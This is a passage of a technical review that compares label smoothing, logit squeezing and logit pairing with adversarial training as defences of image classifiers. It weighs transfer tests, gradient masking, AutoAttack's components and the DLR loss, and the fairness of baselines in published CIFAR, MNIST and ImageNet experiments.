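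The strongest evidence for label smoothing as a defence against transfer attacks is the smoothed network's minimum accuracy of 66.7%. The adversarially trained network's minimum was 55.7%, and no other network's was above 56.4%.

But the ranking depends on the source. On images from an ordinary network, the undefended target scores lowest, at 26.8%, and all three networks that trained on attacked images beat label smoothing. On images from an adversarially trained network, the undefended target scores 75.1%, which is 17 points above adversarial training and half a point below label smoothing. Testing with only that source would make adversarial training look much less robust than no defence.

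Perturbations transfer best between networks that have learned similar features, as networks trained in similar ways tend to do. Transfer also depends on the strength of the source, the network on which the perturbations are made. Kannan and colleagues had seen this on ImageNet with a defence called ensemble adversarial training. Its accuracy on transferred images was 66.6% in earlier tests, whose sources had trained on attacks of one or two steps, but fell to 47.1% when the source was trained with adversarial logit pairing. They therefore recommended sources trained on multi-step attacks, since images from such networks seemed more likely to transfer. The CIFAR-10 results support this advice for adversarially trained targets, but for an ordinary target such a source is about the weakest choice.

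The smoothed network's high minimum accuracy is also due in good part to its clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell 20.2 points under the worst attack, compared with 20.1 for the adversarially trained network. Users benefit from the higher remaining accuracy whatever its cause, but the comparison gives little sign that smoothing resists the worst of these attacks any better than adversarial training.

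In the table, the combination network is more accurate on adversarial images made on an ordinary network (71.5%) than on clean images (68.5%). Such perturbations can occasionally correct a mistake, but a gain of three points on 10,000 test images is surprising. The clean and transfer results may come from different training runs, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

The advantage did not extend to CIFAR-100, where the lowest score across the five sources was 31.6% for the smoothed network, 31.7% for the ordinary one and 32.4% for the adversarially trained one.

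### A longer attack on the source

When Summers and Dinneen lengthened the transfer attack from ten steps to 1,000, the smoothed network's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 60.8%. The source was presumably another smoothed network, because 67.3% matches the entry for a smoothed source and a smoothed target. Ten steps had been too few for that source. In the white-box test, a smoothed network still classified 41.7% of the images correctly after ten steps, so many of the images used in the transfer attack probably did not fool even the network they were made on.

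The 6.5-point drop is small compared with the collapse under a white-box attack of the same length, and 60.8% is still above adversarial training's minimum of 55.7%. Summers and Dinneen took this as support for using smoothing against transfer attacks. They suggest that smoothing resists both transfer attacks and short white-box attacks because it makes adversarial examples harder to find.

This explanation can account for weak attacks from a smoothed source, but not for the result with an ordinary source. In that case the attack searches only on the ordinary network, so the smoothed target's loss surface does not affect the search. Yet the smoothed target scored 66.7% on those images and the ordinary target 26.8%. Smoothing must have changed which perturbed images the network gets wrong. It may have moved many of the network's adversarial examples to places that an attack on an ordinary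 network does not search, without reducing their number.

### Squeezing, pairing and the missing controls

Shafahi and colleagues also report that regularized networks beat adversarial training in a transfer test. On CIFAR-10, against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8, their best-known networks with label smoothing and logit squeezing scored 71.58% and 70.75%, compared with 63.39% for adversarial training. Both regularized networks were also trained with Gaussian noise of 20 levels.

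The source was a public adversarially trained network. Shafahi and colleagues copied the 63.39% baseline from the earlier work on that network, which had used an independently trained copy as the source. Only the adversarially trained target was therefore attacked with images made on a network of its own kind. With the same pairing of sources and targets, Summers and Dinneen found that an undefended network beat adversarial training by 17 points. Shafahi and colleagues give no transfer result for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so a lead of seven or eight points cannot be credited to the penalty.

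Their full results suggest that the penalty mattered little. With noise of 20 levels, accuracy on the transferred images was 71.74%, 71.17% and 71.58% at smoothing strengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95, although the last network trained for twice as long. The amount of noise had a much clearer effect. At a strength of 0.2, raising the noise from 20 to 30 and then 40 levels lowered accuracy on these images from 71.74% to 67.53% and then 64.39%, and clean accuracy from 92.94% to 91.08% and then 87.97%.

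The MNIST experiments did include noise without a penalty. This time the attacks were made on an ordinary network, with a budget of 0.3. The networks tested are the same as in the white-box comparison on MNIST.

| Training | Accuracy on transferred PGD images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise alone | 89.44% |
| Logit squeezing alone | 24.52% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | 89.47% |
| Label smoothing alone | 21.26% |
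| Label smoothing with noise | 88.83% |
| Adversarial training | 96.81% |

Squeezing added 0.03 points to the result for noise alone, and smoothing subtracted 0.61. In the white-box test, the penalties had appeared to add nearly 70 points. So on MNIST, noise accounts for nearly all of the regularized networks' resistance to transferred images, and adversarial training is still seven points ahead. The result for smoothing alone conflicts with the idea that smoothing generally protects against images made on an ordinary source model, though the perturbation budget here is about ten times that of the CIFAR-10 tests.

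Kannan and colleagues found much smaller differences. On MNIST, logit squeezing scored 96.8% on transferred images and adversarial training 96.0%. On SVHN, clean logit pairing scored 55.8% and adversarial training 55.4%. These results support their claim that the methods are competitive against transfer attacks. But the MNIST images came from an independent, adversarially trained copy of the same small network, so the source was again more like the baseline than like the squeezed network. A different source could easily reverse a lead of less than a point.

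### A smoothed network that transferred images broke

In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) obtained nearly the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result above. They trained a wide 34-layer network with strong smoothing, which set the target at 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others. The network's clean accuracy was 94.74%. They then attacked it with images made on an ordinarily trained network, at their standard budget of 8/255.

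| Attack on the ordinary source | Smoothed target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.31% | 84.75% |
| PGD | 8.15% | 85.15% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 9.23% | 85.19% |

The smoothed network classified 8.15% of the transferred PGD images correctly, compared with 74.83% under a 20-step white-box attack. An attack made without access to the network did far more damage than one that used its gradients, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. It also means that an attack on an ordinary network could still find adversarial examples for the smoothed one. For at least 86% of the test images, the smoothed network classified the clean version correctly and the transferred version incorrectly.

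It is hard to say why this result differs so much from the 66.7% that Summers and Dinneen report. They used a smaller network with lower clean accuracy, and their attack may have transferred less well, since an undefended target still had 26.8% accuracy under it. Fu and colleagues report no result for an undefended target, so there is no way to compare the strength of the two transfer attacks.

In their table, a second adversarially trained network scored higher on the transferred PGD images (88.63%) than on clean images (84.92%), so some of the figures may come from different networks or contain a mistake. But unless the smoothed network's 8.15% is wrong by much more than a few points, label smoothing does not reliably protect against transfer attacks, even on the dataset where it had looked best.

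### Attackers with more or less than a saved image

Evaluators don't search for the target's own errors when they make a saved set, even a large one. A target that classifies every saved image correctly may still have adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

An attacker who can query the target does not need to rely on transfer. SPSA and Square Attack, which use only the target's scores, reduced the accuracy of some networks trained with label smoothing and logit squeezing to below 10%.

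In some settings, attackers are limited to transfer attacks. *PubDef* describes an attacker who has full access to every public model for the same task and can send adversarial images to the target, but cannot run a query attack. The paper considers this realistic for authentication and malware detection, where a single failure may expose the attacker, and for systems with a separate defence against repeated queries. The attacker can still choose the source model and the attack algorithm, so a defence has to withstand the best available combination.

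Transfer tests can also exaggerate the threat. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that in most published tests the source and target models share some training data, which gives the attacker knowledge that a real one may lack. In the MNIST test by Kannan and colleagues, the two models also had the same architecture, although they define a black-box attacker as one who does not know the target's architecture.

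### What a fixed perturbed dataset can measure

Testing a classifier on a fixed set of perturbed images measures its accuracy against an attacker who uses the same source models and attack algorithms that produced the set. This is a legitimate measurement if the report lists the source models, how they were trained, and the attack and its settings. It is useful in practice for a system that may face images copied from a public collection or made with a public model.

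Such a set can also show that a network is not robust. Every saved image that stays within the budget and changes the network's correct answer to a wrong one is an adversarial example for that network, whichever network it was made on. A low score is therefore strong evidence against a defence, though a high score is only weak evidence for it. If the score is lower than the accuracy under a white-box attack, as it was for Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples and needs improving.

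A comparison of defences should include an undefended target, and its attack images should come from an ordinary source and from sources trained in the same way as each target. If the attacker can submit only one version of each image, the lowest score across the sources is a reasonable summary, because the attacker has to choose a source in advance. If the attacker can submit every version, the right summary is the per-image worst case. On that measure, the smoothed network in the five-by-five table would score at most 66.7%, and possibly much less, because different sources may fool it on different images.

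## Which attacks are strong enough to settle the question

An evaluator has to attack the network itself, instead of reusing adversarial images generated on another network, to get a tight upper bound on robust accuracy. Supporters and critics of logit regularization disagree over how strong that attack must be. Longer runs and thousands of restarts had already lowered several early robust-accuracy figures. But a long attack can still fail if it maximizes the wrong objective or uses the wrong step size.

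### What the cross-entropy asks the attack to do

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - q_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Here $q_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. An attack that follows this gradient lowers the correct logit with weight $1-p_y$ and raises each wrong logit with weight $p_k$. When a network is very confident in the correct class, all these weights are close to zero. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, but networks normally run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. If the correct logit exceeds each of nine others by 20, $1-p_y$ is about 0.00000002, so $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and the correct logit no longer contributes to the gradient. At a gap of about 100, the probabilities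 of the wrong classes round to zero too, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD stays where it is.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero at almost every pixel. An attack on the cross-entropy left its accuracy at 79.67%, barely below the clean accuracy of 81.30%. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, even though it doesn't change any of the network's predictions. Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced the accuracy to 40.22%.

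Logit regularization makes a network less prone to this failure. For the strongly smoothed network of Fu and colleagues, the optimal gap between the correct logit and the others is only 0.75. At that gap, the cross-entropy gradient gives the correct logit a weight of 0.81 and each wrong logit a weight of 0.09, so neither weight rounds to zero and an attack can use the gradient's signs.

Small logits can make cross-entropy gradients misleading. To cause an error, an attack needs to raise only one wrong logit above the correct one, so it should concentrate on the most promising wrong class. Cross-entropy does this automatically when the logits are of ordinary size. If two wrong classes have logits 5 and 1, the first gets $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of the second. Dividing every logit by 16 leaves the predicted classes unchanged but reduces this ratio to $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28. The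 attack then pushes up all the wrong classes almost equally and may not raise any of them enough to cause an error.

Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids this because it considers only the strongest rival:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The margin loss, which is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. Dividing the logits by a positive constant divides the gradient of this loss by the same constant, which doesn't change the gradient's signs unless its values become extremely small.

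The loss used in an attack can decide which defence looks better. A smoothed CIFAR-10 network from Shafahi and colleagues scored 53.93% under the cross-entropy and 40.68% under the logit difference, while adversarial training scored 45.84% and 46.90%. Smoothing would therefore appear about eight points ahead in an evaluation that used only the cross-entropy, and about six points behind in one that used only the logit difference.

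The effect varies widely between networks. Training the same kind of smoothed network for 50% longer gave 47.27% and 37.25%, while a network with somewhat weaker smoothing gave 43.51% and 42.96%. On MNIST, cross-entropy was often the stronger loss. A network with a smoothing strength of 0.2 and heavy noise scored 66.34% under cross-entropy and 70.96% under the logit difference. No single loss is reliable for testing logit-regularized networks, so an evaluator should run several.

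### A loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein designed a loss that depends on neither the level nor the scale of the logits, just as the network's decision does not. They call it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. The table shows three sets of logits that lead to the same decision, with the first class correct.

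| Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit difference (CW) | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 14, 12, 11 (10 added) | 0.17 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 2, 1, 0.5 (halved) | 0.46 | −1 | −0.67 |

For the original logits, the numerator is 4 − 2 and the denominator is 4 − 1. Adding 10 to every logit changes neither difference, and halving the logits halves both, so the ratio stays the same. The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it misclassifies it. For example, logits of 2, 3 and 1 give a loss of +0.5.

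The denominator also affects which points the attack moves towards. Logits of (4, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 3) have the same logit difference, −1, but their DLR values are −0.33 and −1. The attack therefore tends towards points where one rival logit is well above the others.

This preference has an awkward consequence for label smoothing, which trains all the wrong logits towards the same value. If they were exactly equal, with a gap of $m$ below the correct logit, every clean image would have the lowest possible DLR value, −1. Differentiating the formula at such a point gives

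$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - \nabla_x z_{\pi_3}}{m}.$$

The correct logit has no effect at the start of the attack, which begins by separating the logits of two wrong classes. These are almost equal, so the choice of which one to raise is close to arbitrary. Later steps take the correct logit into account, but by then the attack may already be directed at a poor target. An obvious remedy is to target each wrong class in turn, which Croce and Hein adopted because it worked better on nearly all the CIFAR and ImageNet networks they tested.

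### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so an evaluator has nothing to tune. Two of the attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically.

APGD begins with steps of twice the perturbation budget. At a budget of 8 levels, one step of 16 can move a pixel across its whole allowed range, which helps the attack jump over small dips in the loss. Each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size, narrowing the search, if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

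In AutoAttack, APGD first runs on the cross-entropy for 100 steps from one starting point. This part is untargeted.

APGD then runs on a targeted form of DLR, for 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. For a target class $t$ the loss is

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}.$$

On CIFAR-10 the nine targets cover every wrong class. On CIFAR-100 they cover nine out of 99.

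The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, rather than the highest loss within a budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point, moves towards that boundary, and repeats. It also tries nine target classes, with 100 steps each. If the smallest perturbation it finds fits within the budget, the image counts as broken.

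Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's scores, runs last with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The attacks differ enough that one can succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 network, FAB left accuracy at its clean level of 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. On another network, whose clean accuracy was 93.52%, APGD on the cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 89.48%, Square Attack to 35.82%, and targeted DLR to 0.00%. Across all the networks, targeted DLR was at most 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while APGD on the cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

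### Fifty published defences, tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 49 networks without random components, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that of the original evaluation, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. The accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

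Two of the networks that lost the most accuracy are relevant to logit regularization. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that both used smoothed labels, though both were also trained on perturbed images, so neither defence is free of adversarial training. Their reported accuracies of 60.6% and 68.7% fell to 36.64% and 36.45%. They had seemed far more robust than networks with plain adversarial training but were in fact less robust.

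The targeted attack was essential for these two networks. Untargeted DLR with five restarts left their accuracy at 48.96% and 49.40%, and targeted DLR with nine target classes lowered it to 37.29% and 37.54%. The same change lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by less than two percentage points. This fits the calculation above, in which untargeted DLR starts with an almost arbitrary choice between equal rival classes, although other features of the two defences may contribute.

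### Label smoothing against a better search

A better loss does not always make an attack strong enough. Fu and colleagues kept the budget at 8/255 and varied the attack on their smoothed network, which they had trained without Gaussian noise. They also attacked a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method.

| Attack | Loss | Smoothed | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | Cross-entropy | 64.01% | 52.32% |
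| PGD, 20 steps | Cross-entropy | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 20 steps | Logit difference | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| PGD with 18 restarts, changing the target class | Logit difference | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD, 100 steps | Cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD with 20 restarts from varied logits | Logit difference | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Replacing the cross-entropy with the logit difference barely changed the smoothed network's accuracy under attack, whereas it changed accuracy by 13 points in the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues. Ordinary PGD was weak here because of its search method. APGD used the same cross-entropy but lowered accuracy from 74.83% to 6.86%, mostly because its steps were large and adaptable. Doubling the number of ordinary PGD steps from 10 to 20 weakened the attack because Fu and colleagues also halved the step size.

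The last attack in the table, output diversified initialization, chooses starting points that make the network's logits differ as much as possible between restarts. Random starts change the pixels but may barely change the logits of a smoothed network. With 20 varied starts, the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.15%. The starting point also mattered in a separate $\ell_2$ test with the original form of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which can start outside the budget. Accuracy was 37.83% when the attack started from the image being attacked and 8.49% when it started from a completely black image.

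The adversarially trained network's accuracy was about three points lower under the strongest attack in the table than under the weakest. The question is settled for the smoothed network, because its robust accuracy at this budget is at most 0.15%.

### Imbalanced gradients

Ma and colleagues suggest why smoothing misdirects even an attack with a sensible loss. The logit difference has two parts, and an attack can make progress by raising the highest incorrect logit or by lowering the correct one. If these require opposite changes to a pixel, the part with the larger gradient determines which change the attack makes.

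Suppose brightening a pixel by one unit lowers the correct logit by 3 and the rival's by 1. The rival's logit minus the correct one then rises by 2, so the attack brightens the pixel. But the correct logit may soon stop falling, with the rival's still below it. Darkening the pixel could have been the better choice if the rival's logit keeps rising in that direction and eventually overtakes the correct one. The gradient of the difference at the clean image doesn't show this, because the larger change in the correct logit determines its sign.

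Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients. They suspect that label smoothing is a common cause, because it trains the network to give all the wrong classes the same logit for every image, which flattens the gradients of those logits and lets the gradient of the correct logit dominate. On four of the five adversarially trained defences they examined this way, an attack that raised only the highest wrong logit was more effective than one that used the full logit difference.

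Their Margin Decomposition attack exploits this finding. For the first 20 of its 100 steps it follows only one part of the loss, switching parts from one restart to the next, and then it follows the full logit difference. They tested it on wide CIFAR-10 networks with and without a smoothing strength of 0.5:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
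| Ordinary with smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Label smoothing seems to add 11 points to ordinary training and 6 points to adversarial training under PGD, but it adds nothing to either under the stronger attack. This test is cleaner than most because the networks in each pair differ only in their training labels.

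To measure the imbalance directly, an evaluator can take the pixels where the two parts disagree, add up the gradient of the logit difference separately for the pixels each part controls, and divide the larger sum by the smaller. A high ratio suggests that PGD may be overestimating robustness, but the ratio does not measure robustness itself. One defence had a higher ratio than two others but was more robust than both, by 11 and 34 points.

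AutoAttack already solves most of this problem, probably because it tries every target. Ma and colleagues replaced two of its four attacks with their own, which lowered accuracy by at most another 0.40 points on any of 17 defences. AutoAttack's fixed suite was also stronger than the specialized Margin Decomposition attack alone on one defence with smoothed labels, where accuracy was 73.05% under PGD, 45.07% under Margin Decomposition and 36.46% under AutoAttack.

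### What a fixed suite can miss

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. Liu and colleagues note that the RobustBench leaderboard, which covered more than 120 defences when they wrote, lists a best known accuracy for each defence beside its AutoAttack figure. The two figures can differ when another attack did better than AutoAttack.

A fixed suite can fail in several ways. It runs the cross-entropy attack from only one start and gives the random search only 5,000 queries. Its attacks were chosen to address known failures, and a new defence may cause a different one. APGD did worse than ordinary PGD on some of the networks Croce and Hein tested, mainly where the defence masked gradients and a fixed step of twice the budget worked best. Developers can also tune a defence until it scores well on a public test, perhaps without meaning to exploit the test's gaps.

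An adaptive attack is designed around a specific defence. The evaluator studies how the defence works, guesses why a standard attack would fail on it, and changes the attack accordingly. This is a natural part of a white-box test under Carlini and colleagues' rule that the attacker knows the defence. Following general guidelines does not guarantee a good adaptive attack. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' advice could overestimate robustness.

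For logit regularization, the published failures suggest that an adaptive attack should use a loss that ignores the scale of the logits and should target each wrong class separately. It should begin with large steps, which Mosbach and colleagues found helped against networks trained with logit squeezing. Some restarts should begin from images that already fool an ordinary network, because such images alone reduced the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' smoothed network to 8.15%. For networks trained with noise, some starts should lie at the edge of the perturbation budget, because the loss may be smooth close to the image and irregular farther out. Each of these changes needs only a few lines of code.

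The value of a failed adaptive attack as evidence depends on the attacker's skill and effort, which readers find hard to judge. A fixed suite of attacks has the advantage that everyone runs the same test. The two kinds of test complement each other, and a defence claimed to be robust without adversarial training needs to survive both.

### Has the attack finished?

An attack can stall, so the common check of adding steps until accuracy stops falling is necessary but doesn't show that the attack is complete. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven step sizes from twice the perturbation budget down to a hundredth of it. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value that APGD reached.

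This matters for the squeezed CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues, whose accuracy levelled off near 41% in long attack runs. Comparing the final losses of several such runs would be a better check. If the losses differ widely, most of the runs have missed the maximum.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined whether the path of an attack reveals more than its result. He trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, and recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. He trained one network on attacks with a budget of 0.1 and another on attacks with a budget of 0.2. At a budget of 0.2, the first network's accuracy under PGD with three restarts was 8.35% and the second's was 68.24%, but their average loss curves looked similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440.

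Durgule concludes that smooth loss curves are a poor guide to robustness. His comparison is weak evidence for this, because he recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar accuracy under attack (72.98% and 75.26%) and similar curves would be expected. His figures on gradient direction are more useful. At the start of an attack, the gradients at successive steps agreed closely for the network trained at 0.1 (average cosine similarity 0.76) and only weakly for the other (0.20), yet the other network was more robust. Consistent gradients are therefore a poor sign of robustness, which is a reason for caution about the smooth loss plots that Shafahi and colleagues offered for their squeezed network.

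He recommends recording the step at which the network first misclassifies each image. This makes sense as a convergence check, because if many images are first misclassified in the last few steps, the attack needed more steps. But the study covers one small architecture, includes no logit-regularized network and does not use AutoAttack.

### A logit penalty added to input masking

A recent experiment shows how much measured robustness can still depend on the attack's loss. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* that a network is fragile where an image is strongly aligned with the gradient of the loss on that image. They test the idea with a defence that runs no attack during training. They take an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and select the training images that it gets wrong or classifies with very low confidence. For each image, they normalize the pixel values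 and their gradients, multiply the two at each pixel, and blend random noise into the pixels with the largest products. The network then trains on the altered images. The defence does not alter images at test time.

A second version adds a penalty on the spread of the logits, averaged over the original and the masked image:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(z_k - \bar z\big)^2,$$

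where $\bar z$ is the mean of the image's logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 the penalty is 1.56. Like label smoothing, and unlike squeezing, it ignores a constant added to all the logits.

The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR |
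|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, masking | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ResNet-18, masking and logit penalty | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| EfficientNet-B0, masking | 83.91% | 69.10% | 68.28% | 0.20% |
| EfficientNet-B0, masking and logit penalty | 81.18% | 48.48% | 21.89% | 28.36% |
| EfficientNet-B0, TRADES | 56.88% | 30.65% | 30.48% | 28.05% |
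| ViT-Tiny, masking | 71.49% | 39.19% | 29.49% | 13.96% |
| ViT-Tiny, masking and logit penalty | 71.24% | 43.15% | 14.59% | 15.91% |
| ViT-Tiny, TRADES | 71.95% | 32.95% | 32.46% | 35.51% |

With masking alone, the ResNet-18 appears far more robust than an adversarially trained model under both PGD and APGD on the cross-entropy loss, and the two attacks give results within one percentage point of each other. Changing the loss reduced accuracy under attack to 1.28%, exposing a weakness that a better search on the cross-entropy would have missed.

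Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the second version raises the DLR figure to 43.29%, slightly above TRADES. But the same change lowers the other APGD figure from 77.02% to 36.92%, and the lower figure gives the tighter upper bound on robustness. That bound therefore rises from 1.28% to 36.92% for the ResNet-18, still more than five points below the 42.27% for TRADES. It rises from 0.20% to 21.89% for the EfficientNet-B0 and barely changes for the ViT-Tiny, and adversarial training stays ahead on all three models.

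The logit penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The second version also has a term that pulls the network's prediction for a masked image towards its prediction for a blank image of the same average brightness. A blank image carries almost no information about the class, so this term probably discourages confident predictions too. Zhang and colleagues report no run with only one of the two additions.

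The gap between PGD and APGD in the second row is also a warning sign. Both attacks use the same cross-entropy loss, but their results differ by 26 points, compared with 0.2 for TRADES. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network showed the same pattern before stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues say that their defences are demonstrations of a theory and that they do not claim to have tested them under the full AutoAttack suite. Their comparison leaves out FAB, Square Attack and any attack adapted to the masking or the penalty. They also do not combine the two APGD results image by image. Different images may survive each attack, so the share of images that the best ResNet-18 classifies correctly under both could be anywhere between zero and 36.92%.

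## What a comparison has to hold equal

A strong attack gives a good estimate of one network's robustness. The claim that logit regularization can replace adversarial training compares two networks, so it depends just as much on the adversarially trained baseline. If that baseline is poor, logit regularization looks good by comparison, even under a perfect attack.

### A baseline trained on two attack steps

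The CIFAR-100 experiment by Shafahi and colleagues uses a weak attack and a weak baseline. They trained two networks with logit squeezing, which differ only in the number of updates, and a third network of the same architecture with adversarial training. The table gives each network's accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy at a budget of 8.

| Training | Clean | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
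|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing, 80,000 updates | 69.80% | 30.68% | 22.91% | 18.69% | 18.09% |
| Squeezing, 160,000 updates | 70.21% | 37.08% | 30.91% | 26.47% | 26.00% |
| Adversarial training | 67.94% | 20.08% | 17.08% | 16.49% | 16.50% |

The better squeezed network leads by 17.0 points under a 7-step attack and by 9.5 points under a 200-step attack. The other squeezed network's lead shrinks from 10.6 points to 1.6. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from the short attack.

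The remaining lead depends on the baseline, which was trained against a two-step attack. In their own analysis of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues class two-step PGD as a weak adversary and seven-step PGD as a strong one. The baseline's robust accuracy of 16.50% would place it below all 38 networks that Croce and colleagues list on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100 at this budget. The last of those, a much smaller network, has 18.95%. The better squeezed network, at 26.00%, would come 37th. Both placings are generous, because the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack than the one used to measure these two networks.

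Computing time is the best argument for the two-step baseline. Even with two steps, adversarial training took 34.3 hours, compared with 28.8 for the longer squeezing run. A seven-step attack needs eight pairs of passes per update instead of three, so the stronger baseline would have taken about 91 hours. It is reasonable to compare methods on a day's computation, but the baseline should then be the best adversarial training possible in a day, and researchers were already working on faster versions. One of these, *Fast is better than free* (2020), has a robust accuracy of 43.21% on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. The lowest figure that Shafahi and colleagues report for their wide squeezed CIFAR-10 network under long attacks is 40.94%, although that network's clean accuracy is seven points higher.

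Training effort also matters. In the table, doubling the number of updates raised the squeezed network's accuracy under the 200-step attack by 7.9 points. The table includes only one adversarially trained network, so we can't tell how longer training would have affected it.

### Budget, architecture and training data

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 scores 45.84% in the comparison by Shafahi and colleagues and 6.7% in the one by Mosbach and colleagues. Both figures are correct, but the first is for a wide network at a perturbation budget of 8 levels under 20 steps of PGD, while the second is for a small 20-layer network at a budget of 16 under 400 steps with 100 restarts. The attack explains only part of the gap, since the small network scored 16.0% even under ten steps from one start. The rest comes from differences in budget, architecture and training, and the two papers don't provide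 enough information to separate their effects.

Comparing the squeezed network's 52.55% from one paper with adversarial training's 6.7% from the other gives a meaningless lead of 46 points. The 6.7%, measured at a budget of 16, is also a weak baseline, because a classifier that labels every image "cat" is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and no attack can lower that.

Small mismatches in the budget are common too. An older copy of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, marks several entries that used 0.031, or 7.9 levels, instead of 8. Summers and Dinneen used 0.03, or 7.65 levels. These differences probably matter little when the gap between two defences is large, but they could account for a one-point gap.

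Changing only the architecture can change a result considerably. Kannan and colleagues applied adversarial logit pairing to two ImageNet networks. On transferred images, InceptionV3 had 46.7% accuracy and ResNet-101 had 36.0%, a difference of almost 11 points. In the white-box test, ResNet-101 did better, with 30.2% to InceptionV3's 27.9%. A comparison between a defence on one architecture and a baseline on the other could therefore favour either side.

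Extra training data can also distort a comparison. Mosbach and colleagues tested two Tiny ImageNet networks that used adversarial logit pairing. They trained one from scratch, while Kannan and colleagues had first trained the other on the full ImageNet. Under the default attack, the network trained from scratch scored 17.2% and the pretrained one 31.8%. Full adversarial training from scratch scored 25.5%, so it beat logit pairing only when neither network had the extra data. Under the strongest attack, the three scores were 0.8%, 3.6% and 16.3% respectively, and adversarial training was well ahead of both logit-pairing networks.

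Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, has to match as well. Summers and Dinneen trained a CIFAR-10 network with mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 6.1% to 30.8%, but accuracy under ten steps of PGD stayed at 0%. An evaluator who used mixup only for the defended network and tested with FGSM would credit the defence with nearly 25 percentage points that came from mixup. Gaussian noise raises the same problem for squeezing and smoothing, since on MNIST it accounted for nearly all of their resistance to transferred images. All 19 regularized CIFAR-10 networks that Shafahi and colleagues list were trained on noisy images, and the list includes no network trained with noise but without regularization.

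### Different kinds of adversarial training

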